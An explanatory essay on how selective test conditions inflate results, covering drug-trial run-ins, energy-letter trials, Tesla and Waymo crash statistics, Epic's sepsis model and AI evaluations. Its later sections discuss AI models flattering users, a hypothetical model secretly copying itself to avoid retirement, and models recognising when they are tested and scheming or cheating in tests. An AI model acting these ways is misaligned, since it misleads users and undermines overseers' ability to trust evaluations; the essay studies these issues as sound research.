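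Because everyone in such a run-in takes the drug, researchers can't tell which deaths it caused. The CAST II trial, which tested a drug for irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, avoided this problem by randomising patients to the drug or placebo during the run-in too. Many more patients died on the drug than on placebo, and the researchers stopped the trial early. In its predecessor, CAST, researchers had randomised only patients whose irregular beats fell by at least 70% on treatment. Even in this favourable group, the drugs more than doubled the death rate. This was strong evidence against the drugs, like a bad result from a hand-picked site in the two-city game.

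### Who leaves during a run-in

A placebo run-in changes who enters a trial, even though it cannot identify people who react badly to the drug. Rees, Mott and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized controlled trials*, studied a three-month run-in for a trial of calcium and vitamin D to prevent bowel polyps. Of 2,573 medically eligible people, 314 (12%) failed it, two-thirds of them because they took fewer than 80% of their tablets. The odds of failing were 2.8 times as high for men who had not finished high school as for men who had been to college. Women in poorer physical health were also more likely to fail. Among men, the failure rate ranged from 2% at one study centre to 24% at another. People who blamed the tablets for a symptom had at least 12 times the odds of failing, although most participants were taking a placebo.

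Researchers who use run-ins argue that some trials would be impractical without them. Mafham, Bowman and colleagues (2019), in *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials*, describe ASCEND, a British trial of aspirin and fish oil in 15,480 people with diabetes. More than 40% of the people who entered its two-month placebo run-in were never randomised, mostly because they no longer wanted to take part or did not return questionnaires. If the trial had included them and 40% of its participants had taken no tablets, the average effect would have fallen to 60% of its full size, and ASCEND would have needed about 43,000 people for the same statistical power.

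Mafham and colleagues expect the treatments' proportional effects to hold for people outside the trial, but expect the absolute benefits and harms to vary with age, illness and social deprivation. A harm rate is an absolute measure, so this defence of generalising trial results does not apply to it.

### Trials with and without run-ins

Two reviews have tested whether run-ins change published results, and they reached different conclusions. Hulshof, Zuidema and colleagues (2019), in *Run‐in periods and clinical outcomes of antipsychotics in dementia*, pooled placebo-controlled trials of antipsychotic drugs for symptoms such as agitation. They concluded that run-ins might have led researchers to overestimate the drugs' benefits and, especially, underestimate their side effects. Murphy, O'Donnell and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects*, examined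 trials of drugs that prevent heart attacks and strokes by lowering blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. They matched each run-in trial to trials without a run-in that tested the same class of drug and had similar patients, comparison treatments and outcomes, and found no significant difference in estimated treatment effects.

| | Antipsychotics in dementia | Heart attack and stroke prevention |
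|---|---|---|
| Trials with a run-in | 29 | 66 |
| Trials without a run-in | 6 | 111 |
| Measure of benefit | Symptom reduction in standard deviations (higher is better) | Relative risk of a cardiovascular event (lower is better) |
| Benefit with a run-in (95% interval) | 0.170 (0.112 to 0.227) | 0.83 (0.80 to 0.87) |
| Benefit without a run-in (95% interval) | 0.142 (−0.047 to 0.331) | 0.88 (0.84 to 0.91) |
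| Measure of side effects | Odds ratio for drowsiness | Relative risk of stopping the drug because of an adverse event |
| Side effects with a run-in (95% interval) | 2.8 (2.3 to 3.5) | 1.22 (1.06 to 1.40) |
| Side effects without a run-in (95% interval) | 3.5 (1.2 to 10.7) | 1.19 (1.06 to 1.34) |

In the dementia trials, movement problems and deaths followed the same pattern as drowsiness. The odds ratio for death was 1.4 with a run-in and 1.6 without. But the comparison group had only six trials, so all these differences could easily be due to chance. For drowsiness, the figure with a run-in is 0.8 times the figure without one, with a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 2.4 for that ratio.

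Hulshof and colleagues suggest that the run-ins removed people who could not tolerate the drugs. Such removals can explain little of the difference, because only two of the 29 run-ins used the drug under study. The others used a placebo or allowed time for earlier medicines to leave the body.

The cardiovascular comparison is more precise but does not rule out a modest exaggeration. In the main analysis of 32 run-in trials and 76 matched trials, the relative risk was 0.95 times as high with a run-in (interval 0.90 to 1.01). An analysis without matching gave a statistically significant ratio of 0.94, but the difference lost significance after adjustment for features such as age and trial size. Murphy and colleagues conclude that any real difference is too small to affect treatment guidelines. Most of these run-ins also used only a placebo (42 of the 66), while 14 used only an active treatment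 and nine used both.

The two reviews' results are more similar than their conclusions. Both found a slightly larger benefit in trials with a run-in, and the dementia review is too imprecise to contradict the cardiovascular one on side effects. The two fields may still differ. A placebo run-in can remove patients whose agitation settles without treatment, which makes it easier for a drug to do better than placebo on a symptom scale, but it can't identify people who would never have had a heart attack. The dementia trials without run-ins also tested a different mix of drugs, with more use of quetiapine, whereas the cardiovascular review compared drugs of the same class.

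Both reviews compared drug-to-placebo ratios, which would stay the same if a run-in halved side effects in both groups. In the cardiovascular trials, people in the comparison groups stopped treatment because of adverse events at a rate of 12.8 per 1,000 person-years in trials with a run-in and 34.9 in trials without one. The difference was not statistically significant, and Murphy and colleagues say they may have had too little data to detect one.

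### What researchers report about run-ins

A reader can't work out the full side-effect rate without knowing how many people left the run-in because of side effects. Of the 66 cardiovascular trials with a run-in, 38 reported how many people they excluded during it, and only 20 clearly reported how many they excluded because of adverse events.

Reporting is also poor when researchers use a run-in to select people who take their medicine reliably. Davies, Vrijens and colleagues (2025), in *Medication adherence during the run‐in phase of clinical trials*, found 34 such studies in the US trial registry. None had published data on how well participants took their medicine during the run-in, and the reviewers judged all 34 to be at critical risk of bias. Twenty relied on counting leftover pills, which participants can defeat by throwing pills away. In the 15 studies that gave figures, 2,449 of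 8,333 people (29.3%) did not qualify for the main trial, but none of the studies reported how many of them failed because they missed doses.

The same team then surveyed specialists and produced a 20-item guideline, with nine items on methods and 11 on reporting. *Guideline for the Measurement, Analysis and Reporting of Medication Adherence* (Davies, Vrijens and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers choose a measurable pass mark in advance, instead of leaving the decision to each investigator. It also calls for evidence that the pass mark, such as 80% of doses taken, predicts who will take the medicine in the main trial. Only two of the 49 people in the first round of the survey worked for drug or biotechnology companies, which sponsored 33 of the 34 run-ins in the earlier review. The guideline covers only missed doses, not run-ins that remove people because of side effects, which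 can hide more of a drug's harm.

### Counterparts in AI tests

The FDA's guidance is for medicines, but AI developers can select test cases in similar ways. A developer might run its prompts once as a pilot and drop the ones the model fails, perhaps because they seem badly written. Suppose 900 of 1,000 prompts each produce a harmful answer 1% of the time and the other 100 each do so 40% of the time, for an average rate of 4.9%. The pilot would remove about nine of the easier prompts and 40 of the harder ones. The rate in a fresh run on the remaining 951 would be about 3.5%, and a second round of filtering would lower it to about 2.5%.

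Removing faulty prompts is acceptable if the people who decide which prompts are faulty don't know how the model answered. If the developer filters by the model's answers, it should publish the unfiltered rate and limit its claim to the kinds of prompt that remain. It could also rerun a random sample of the dropped prompts, adapting the FDA's advice on patients without the marker.

Keeping only the prompts that failed is a form of prognostic enrichment, useful for testing a safeguard. The 49 failed prompts in this example would fail again about 33% of the time. To detect a halving of the failure rate, a developer would need about 100 prompts like these with the safeguard and 100 without it, compared with about 920 of each from the full set. The 33% figure is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

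Evaluators may also drop runs in which an AI agent crashes, times out or refuses the task. The FDA does not accept the equivalent in drug trials. It lets researchers select reliable pill-takers before randomisation, but not remove unreliable ones from the analysis afterwards, because people who take their pills regularly have different outcomes from people who don't, even when the pills are placebos. If an agent crashes because it deleted its own files, the crash is part of the result. Evaluators can drop a run if the cause lay outside the system, such as a power cut, provided they set the rule beforehand and repeat the run.

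How to count refusals depends on the claim being made. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 40 and fails at the other 30. Its success rate is 30% on all the tasks and 50% on those it attempted. A user would get the 30% rate with the refusals in place. Someone who found a way around them might get a rate closer to 50%, although the refused tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. A developer making a claim about the model's abilities should not count refusals as evidence of inability.

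Tests with human users can have a run-in too. Suppose a company wants to know how often its customers' staff miss an AI agent's mistakes. It invites 200 of them to a training course and tests only the 140 who finish. They miss 5% of the mistakes. If the other 60 would have missed 30%, the rate for the whole group would be 12.5%. The 5% figure is right if the company gives access only to people who have completed the course. If anyone can use the agent, the company should also test people who dropped out or never took the course.

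## Field results compared with the original tests

Once a product or programme is in wide use, researchers can compare its results with those of the tests used to justify it. The comparison is seldom clean, because it requires the same outcome to have been measured in the same way in both settings. The economist Hunt Allcott found an unusually good case in the US company Opower, which sent households letters with energy-saving tips and a comparison of their energy use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, 58 electric utilities had tested the letters in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households.

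### Energy-saving letters at 111 sites

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, used household records from the first ten trials, which covered 508,000 households around the country, to predict the average first-year electricity saving at the next 101 sites. The prediction adjusted for recorded differences between households, so it would have been right if similar households responded alike at every site (the exchangeability condition). It was too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, which is between a fifth and a third of the roughly 2% saving that media reports had led people to expect. In a national programme, the error would have amounted to $560 million to $920 million of electricity.

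Part of the error arose because many utilities started with customers who used a lot of energy and responded more to the letters, then extended the programme to other customers if it went well. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were also more likely to sign up early, and their customers responded more strongly. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait until others had shown that the letters worked, or until conservation rules became stricter. They got smaller savings, perhaps because their customers paid less attention to what the company sent them.

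Allcott does not regard this as bad behaviour. A utility that can run only a small programme gets the most from it by starting with its most responsive customers, and an environmentally minded town that volunteers early isn't trying to make the results look better. The researcher in the two-city game deliberately picked the site where the treatment worked. The differences between early and late utilities made the forecast too high even though they arose largely without anyone choosing sites for their expected savings.

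Allcott doubts that even all 111 trials would support an unbiased national forecast, because the sites also differ in ways nobody recorded. Researchers in an earlier experiment hung neighbour comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb, and found effects three to six times as large as those in the first ten Opower trials. Readers in 2010 should have discounted the early trials but still used them, because randomised trials at other sites predicted a site's result better than non-experimental estimates from the site itself.

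### Carotid surgery outside the trials

Like Rothwell, Allcott discusses carotid endarterectomy, surgery on a diseased neck artery to prevent strokes. Two large trials in the 1990s admitted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the procedure and low death rates. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled.

In a 1998 paper in *JAMA*, David Wennberg and colleagues reported death rates for the operation among about 113,000 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. In the two trials, 0.1% and 0.6% of patients had died around the time of the operation. Among Medicare patients, the rate was 1.4% at hospitals that had taken part in the trials. At other hospitals, it ranged from 1.7% where surgeons performed the operation often to 2.5% where they seldom did.

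The choice of hospitals explains only part of the gap. Medicare patients at the trial hospitals died at more than twice the rate of patients in either trial, probably because they were older and sicker and because not all of their surgeons had passed the trials' vetting. Allcott reports that for some kinds of patient and hospital, drugs might have been better than surgery.

### Driving conditions and Tesla's Autopilot

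Makers of automated driving systems call a system's declared scope its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they designed it. Some companies enforce these limits, for instance by preventing a driverless taxi from leaving a mapped part of a city. Tesla's Autopilot, introduced in 2015, steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road. For years Tesla recommended Autopilot only for freeways, but published its crash rate beside the rate for Teslas driven manually on all roads.

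*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) reanalysed Tesla's quarterly reports from July 2018 to March 2021. Going by those reports, cars on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than Teslas driven manually with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. To adjust for road type, Goodall used a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. In that study, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of manual miles. In a larger national study, crashes were 2.01 times as common per mile off freeways as on them.

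Setting the freeway crash rate at 1 gives the rate that each mix of roads would produce if Autopilot made no difference:

Manual driving: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07

The roads alone would make Autopilot's crash rate 37% lower. After the adjustment, Goodall found that its advantage shrank from 43% to 10%.

That 10% advantage depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01. It would disappear if crashes were more than about 2.3 times as common off freeways as on them. Goodall's ratio covers police-reportable crashes, whereas Tesla counted crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint. In the national study, airbag crashes were slightly more common on freeways, so adjusting for road type would not reduce Tesla's 43%, but the study recorded only about nine such crashes. Tesla's 2025 data, which include far more crashes but define highways differently, give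 a ratio of about 3.5 for manually driven cars. The adjusted figure could therefore be well above or below 10%, and it could not be determined from Tesla's reports because they gave no breakdown by road type.

### The "10 times safer" claim

Tesla's later system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also works on city streets but still needs a supervising driver. In July 2025 the company's finance chief said a car using it was 10 times safer. Reuters (2026) examined the statistic with 11 traffic-safety researchers and found several faults that need different corrections.

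The largest measured fault was an inconsistent definition of a crash. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but compared them with federal figures for crashes that required a tow truck. Many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the US road-safety regulator, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups. He found that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot travelled about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, rather than the 10 times in Tesla's comparison.

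Vehicle age also distorts the comparison. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of most makes have features that prevent crashes. In Tesla's own data, its early cars without such features had two to three times as many airbag crashes per mile as its newer cars on the same type of road, with people driving both. That difference is nearly as large as the threefold advantage left after Benedetti's correction. The two figures can't be directly divided because they come from different datasets, and owners of old and new Teslas may drive differently. But much of the remaining advantage could come from the car rather than from FSD.

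Only the mismatch in road types resembles a narrow test. Tesla's claim of 10 times included Autopilot miles, which were mostly on highways, and compared them with US driving on all roads. In November 2025, Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation and lowered the claim to seven times. Reuters notes that people also use FSD mostly on highways and can switch it off when traffic gets difficult.

Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before impact. Federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD ten seconds before a collision, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving, even if FSD created the danger.

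Tesla's public demonstrations also took place under narrower conditions than the company's claims covered. Elon Musk, the chief executive, said its driverless taxis would not need detailed local maps. But former employees told Reuters that staff spent months filming and labelling the streets of a small zone in Austin, Texas, before the service opened there in June 2025. One said the cars were unreliable outside that zone.

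### Tesla's defence and its figures by road type

Tesla says on its website that it chose the federal data on towed vehicles because those crashes are closest in severity to its own major collisions. It concedes that the assumptions behind the US average could make it too high or too low. It relies more on a comparison between FSD and people driving Teslas, which uses the same sensors and definition of a crash for both.

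In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that Tesla's highway figures showed FSD going 8.9 million miles between major collisions, compared with 5 million for newer Teslas under manual control. That ratio is 1.8, while the comparison with the US average gave 5.9. Newer Teslas are a much better comparison, but Koopman does not accept 1.8 either, because FSD may be used for the easier miles.

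Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, divides the data further. The table shows airbag crashes in North America from January to October 2025. The manual group consists of Teslas with modern safety features.

| Road type | Crashes per million miles, manual | Crashes per million miles, FSD | Reduction with FSD | Share of manual miles | Share of FSD miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
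| Highway | 0.213 | 0.118 | 45% | 46% | 63% |
| Main through road | 0.459 | 0.144 | 69% | 10% | 11% |
| Busier urban street | 0.760 | 0.383 | 50% | 33% | 22% |
| Local street | 0.999 | 0.597 | 40% | 11% | 4% |

Across all roads, manual driving had 0.51 crashes per million miles and FSD had 0.20, a reduction of 61%. If FSD had the same mix of roads as manual driving, its rate would be 0.26 and the reduction 48%. The road mix accounts for 13 percentage points of the reduction, but most of the reduction remains after adjusting for it, unlike in Goodall's analysis of Autopilot. Tesla deserves credit for publishing the rates needed for this calculation.

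The remaining 48% still does not isolate the effect of FSD. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot adjust these figures for traffic, weather, time of day or manoeuvre difficulty, and that drivers may decide when to use FSD based on these factors. It also limits the FSD group to cars with a recent onboard computer, Hardware 4, but describes no such limit for the manual group, so the FSD cars may be newer.

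The five-second rule matters because the table includes only 382 FSD crashes, compared with 12,668 manual ones. Moving 100 crashes from the manual column to FSD would raise the FSD rate by 26% and barely change the manual rate. But the number of FSD crashes would have to almost double to eliminate FSD's advantage. Tesla could count the crashes that happened between five and 30 seconds after a driver took over, but outsiders cannot.

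The mix of roads is also changing. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to Tesla, reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% in the company's November 2025 safety report to 42% a year later. At the rates in the table, that shift would raise FSD's overall crash rate by about 7% with no change in the software. By then, according to the newsletter, Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions.

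### The figures before European regulators

Tesla used its headline US safety figures in Europe while seeking permission to sell FSD there. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) describes letters and emails obtained through public-records requests. In November 2024, Tesla sent the Dutch vehicle regulator, RDW, a link to its safety report. In April 2026, soon after RDW approved FSD, a Tesla manager sent Swedish officials slides saying that cars using it went more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver. The slides also said FSD could have saved 32,000 lives, an estimate based on the assumption that an equally safe Tesla replaces every vehicle in the United States, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

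It is unclear how much these figures influenced anyone. RDW told Reuters that it ran its own tests and does not rely on marketing claims or outside statistics. Swedish officials said they look beyond headline numbers. A Greek regulator, however, defended its plan to approve FSD by citing data from across the Atlantic that showed a large fall in accidents. Its ministry would not say whether the data were Tesla's. Norway's road agency reviewed the evidence from the Dutch assessment and, according to Reuters, told drivers that the safety claims on Tesla's website go beyond what that evidence documents.

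Tesla's European tests covered too little distance to show whether FSD reduces serious crashes. Tesla's engineers drove about 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries, and the company reports no collisions caused by the system's performance. At the North American rate, manually driven Teslas would have about 0.4 airbag crashes over that distance. Zero airbag crashes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate more than seven times the manual one. *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that Tesla therefore used substitutes for crashes, such as hard braking, honking and turn-signal use. Seven traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the work said that some of these are poor signs of danger and that none of the work shows FSD prevents fatal crashes. They also objected to comparing professional drivers who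 know the system with ordinary owners.

Tesla has since released data from European customers, which Reuters reports cover more than 100 million kilometres in five countries between April and August 2026. Cars using FSD had three collisions on highways and nine on other roads, compared with 137 and 490 for cars under manual control. Because these counts come from ordinary owners on European roads, they fit the claim better than any earlier evidence. But they mean little without the distance driven in each mode on each type of road. With only 12 FSD collisions, the true rate could also be about half the observed rate or nearly twice as high.

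By October 2026, seven other EU countries had followed the Netherlands in approving the system. It is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, according to *Q&A* (2026) by ETSC, a European road-safety group. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the next EU meeting on approval across the bloc is on 15 December.

### The response of US regulators

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, did not address Reuters' findings. It referred questions about Tesla's claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment and has taken no enforcement action against the company. In a June 2026 letter, two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated the claims or requested the data behind them. The letter, which Senator Markey's office (2026)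 published, asked for a reply by 6 July. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data* (2026).

The letter lists the mismatched crash definitions, vehicle ages and time windows as separate problems, and also describes a fault in how Tesla counts crashes. Tesla's cars report crashes automatically, so the company may receive no report when a collision destroys the car's communications. Missing reports would remove some of the worst crashes from both of Tesla's figures, but not from the federal figures, which come from police reports. They would therefore distort the comparison with the US average more than the comparison within Tesla's fleet.

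The senators suspect that Tesla chose the towed-vehicle figures on purpose, because the same federal data include airbag crashes, which are a better match. Tesla could have used those instead, but it has given a reason for its choice, and the letter contains no evidence of what its staff intended. The correction from ten to three is the same whether or not the choice was deliberate.

NHTSA could not use its own crash reports to check the claims, because it does not require manufacturers to say how many miles their cars travel. It warns that it does not adjust its data for distance or operational design domain, and describes the reports as an early warning of defects, not a basis for comparing companies. The senators want NHTSA to collect mileage, road type, operating conditions and the method behind any public safety claim.

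### Waymo's matched comparisons

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 11 US metropolitan areas. It compares their crashes with human drivers' crashes of the same severity in the same areas, adjusting for the types of road and neighbourhood the taxis use. Koopman cites its claim of 79% fewer airbag crashes and considers its human benchmark much more careful than Tesla's. The claim also goes little beyond the conditions in which the data were collected. John Scanlon, a safety researcher at Waymo, told Reuters that the work needs "very specific research questions and very specific conclusions".

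Goodall's review of earlier work mentions a finding that other vehicles rear-ended automated cars at five times the rate for human-driven cars. Much of the difference arose because companies tested automated cars largely in cities, where rear-end collisions are more common.

Waymo's own staff wrote the main studies, including a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covers 56.7 million miles. Peer reviewers can judge the method, but the company still controls much of the underlying data. The transport writer David Zipper argued in Bloomberg in January 2026 that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. In their letter, the senators cite that article and note that NHTSA does not require independent checks of any company's safety statistics.

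The mileage is also too small to show much about deaths. Goodall cites an estimate that 100 cars would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years to show with 95% confidence that their fatal crash rate was no worse than the national average. At 25 miles per hour, that is about 270 million miles in total. Crash rates also leave out other kinds of harm. The senators refer to a news report that five Waymo cars blocked emergency workers during a shooting, which a count of airbag deployments would not include. Matching by place and road type does not remove the age difference between Waymo's cars and the human-driven cars around them.

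### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can check a developer's figures on their own patients. Epic, a US medical records software company, sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of them used it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

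Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, which it says customers should do before using it.

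Timing seems to explain a good deal of the gap, though differences between hospitals may also explain some of it. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they also included scores from the three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then a patient's record may contain signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood test, so a high score can be correct without giving them new information.

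A later Michigan study (Fahad Kamran, Jenna Wiens and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2024) separated these cases across about 77,000 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture. The patients and the hospital were the same, so the fall must come from the timing of the scores.

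Epic reworked the model in 2022. The news site STAT reported that the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Local training deals with differences between hospitals, but it would not correct an evaluation that credits the model for scores produced after doctors have begun treatment. Each hospital therefore also has to decide which scores to count.

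## Experiments that vary the test conditions of one AI model

The later Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model kept the patients and the hospital the same and changed only which scores counted. Researchers can test a language model similarly by giving the same version the same task under two conditions. Such experiments show how much a developer could improve a result by choosing one condition over the other. They cannot show that any developer chose its conditions for that reason, because the researchers set the conditions themselves.

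### Phrasing

A chatbot is sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them when it should give a balanced answer. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested whether phrasing affects this. The researchers wrote 40 debatable yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and had a language model turn each question into ten statements on the same point. For example, the statements about whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta included a plain assertion, a belief and a firm conviction. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts, and two AI graders scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

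Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. The average sycophancy score for answers to statements was about 3.6 points higher on the 15-point scale, a gap of 24 percentage points. The more certain the user sounded, the more the models agreed, and "I believe" drew more agreement than "the user believes".

A developer that tested any of these models only with questions would have found almost no sycophancy. If half of its users' messages were statements of opinion, the average score in use would be about 12 percentage points higher than in the test. As a grader, Sonnet 4.5 gave much higher sycophancy scores than GPT-5 did. *Ask Don't Tell*, a web summary by the UK AI Security Institute, lists some limits of the study: the prompts were synthetic, each conversation had a single exchange, and the questions had no clear right answer.

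Researchers often measure sycophancy by comparing a leading question with a neutral one, and the wording of the neutral question can determine the result. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports tests of 106 models on questions that end in a tag such as "right?". Most of the models seemed to resist the user's hint when the comparison used one neutral wording, but the same models looked evenly balanced between resisting and agreeing when it used another. The paper also warns that if developers train their models against one kind of leading question, a test that uses that kind will make the sycophancy look fixed, although the models may still give in to a user who sounds unsure.

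Moving an instruction within a test can change the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) measures how often a model gives in when a user challenges its answer. When the researchers moved an instruction about the answer's format from the challenge to the original question, one small open model gave in more often and another less often. One model's typical reply to the challenge grew from a single character to 284 characters that addressed the user's objection.

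### Answer format

Many safety benchmarks are multiple-choice, while people usually ask chatbots open questions. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both forms. On 70 questions about sycophancy, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion was 19.6 percentage points higher in the open form, but the gap varied a lot between models:

| Model | Resisted, multiple choice | Resisted, open answer |
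|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 comes first in one format and Opus 4.6 in the other, so OpenAI and Anthropic could each publish an accurate result in which its own model wins. Open answers did not always score higher. On a general-knowledge benchmark, which is not a safety test, the models scored 9.2 points higher with multiple choice.

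The scoring method changed along with the format. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while an AI judge scored the open ones, so part of each gap may come from the scoring. Gringras therefore treats the gap as a difference between two ways of measuring, not a change in how safe the model is. The same problem arises when comparing published scores, because developers' scores can differ in both format and scoring method.

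Having a model take an action instead of describing it is a bigger change of format. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) imagine asking a model whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid being retired. The question sets out the relevant facts and offers two answers. An agent working at the company in that scenario would have to find the news of its retirement among a mass of emails, chat messages and files, and could act in many ways. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young therefore argue that the model's answer is unlikely to represent what the agent would do, but they accept that this is an open empirical question.

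### Configuration and safeguards

Gringras's main experiment tested six models both directly and inside three arrangements of software. In the arrangement that splits a question into pieces, scores fell by 7.3 points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. Across all the benchmarks, Opus 4.6 lost 15.5 points, while Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 each gained just under one point.

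Much of the loss occurred because the software split up multiple-choice questions and left the answer options out of most of the separate model calls. Gringras restored the options to every call for 200 questions. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when used directly, 157 when the software split the questions, and 186 when every call included the options. GPT-5.2 recovered less (176, 146 and 158), and Llama 4 did not recover (158, 143 and 143). A company that deploys a model with such software can't assume that the model's published score still applies, but a lower score doesn't prove that the model has become more willing to do harm.

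In another arrangement, a second copy of the model checked each answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy could then revise its answer once. This safeguard lowered the average score across all the benchmarks by only 0.8 points. It raised resistance to sycophancy by 2.1 points and truthfulness by 4.1 points, but its effect on a test of social bias depended on the type of question. Some questions in that test come with a passage that does not contain the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". Accuracy on these questions rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but accuracy on questions whose passage did contain the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A developer that reported only the first type would show a gain of 1.8 points and leave out a loss of 17 points.

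Gringras worked alone and used Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, to build most of the testing software. The loss from splitting questions was still 5.6 points with Opus 4.6 excluded. Even so, Gringras wants an independent team to repeat the experiment with software built using another model.

Dubois and colleagues also tested three safeguards against a control that simply asked the model to respond. Telling the model not to be sycophantic reduced sycophancy. On the scale of their statistical model, telling it to rephrase the user's statement as a question before answering reduced sycophancy about 1.6 times as much, and having a separate model do the rephrasing reduced it about 2.7 times as much.

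Neither experiment tested the filters that companies build into their chatbots. The 100-fold difference in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation came from a commercial configuration, but it combined the effects of the harness and the system prompt.

### Language

Language can affect how reliably an AI agent works, as well as whether a model refuses harmful requests. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) tested four agents on a benchmark in which an agent handles retail customers' requests and a second AI model plays the customer. Across 4,320 runs, the customer wrote in either English or Chinese. The language made no clear difference to the overall success rate, but for one agent it changed the share of runs that broke down by a factor of two to ten.

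Translating the agent's rules, tool descriptions or error messages into Chinese was associated with fewer breakdowns, but the effect reversed when Chen repeated the language comparison with airline customers. An evaluator therefore could not use the effect of language in one kind of task to correct a result from another. The study measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they did harm.

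In the same experiment, a scoring fault had a much larger effect than language did. To check a run, the benchmark's scoring function worked out the correct state of the customer database but left that state in place. Chen's software scored each run again after it ended, so it often compared the correct answer with itself. Fixing this lowered the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered individual agents' rates by 24 to 34 percentage points and changed which agent ranked first.

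### Contexts that look like tests

Many safety tests look so unlike ordinary use that a model can recognise them. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of traditional test runs as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. They relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the misclassified conversations came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

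A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 would scheme or cheat, its written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Anthropic looked for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity and found them in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models all had internal signals that distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUC above 0.7.

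Some developers now check whether their models recognise when they are being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentioned being tested during safety tests and during real traffic. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

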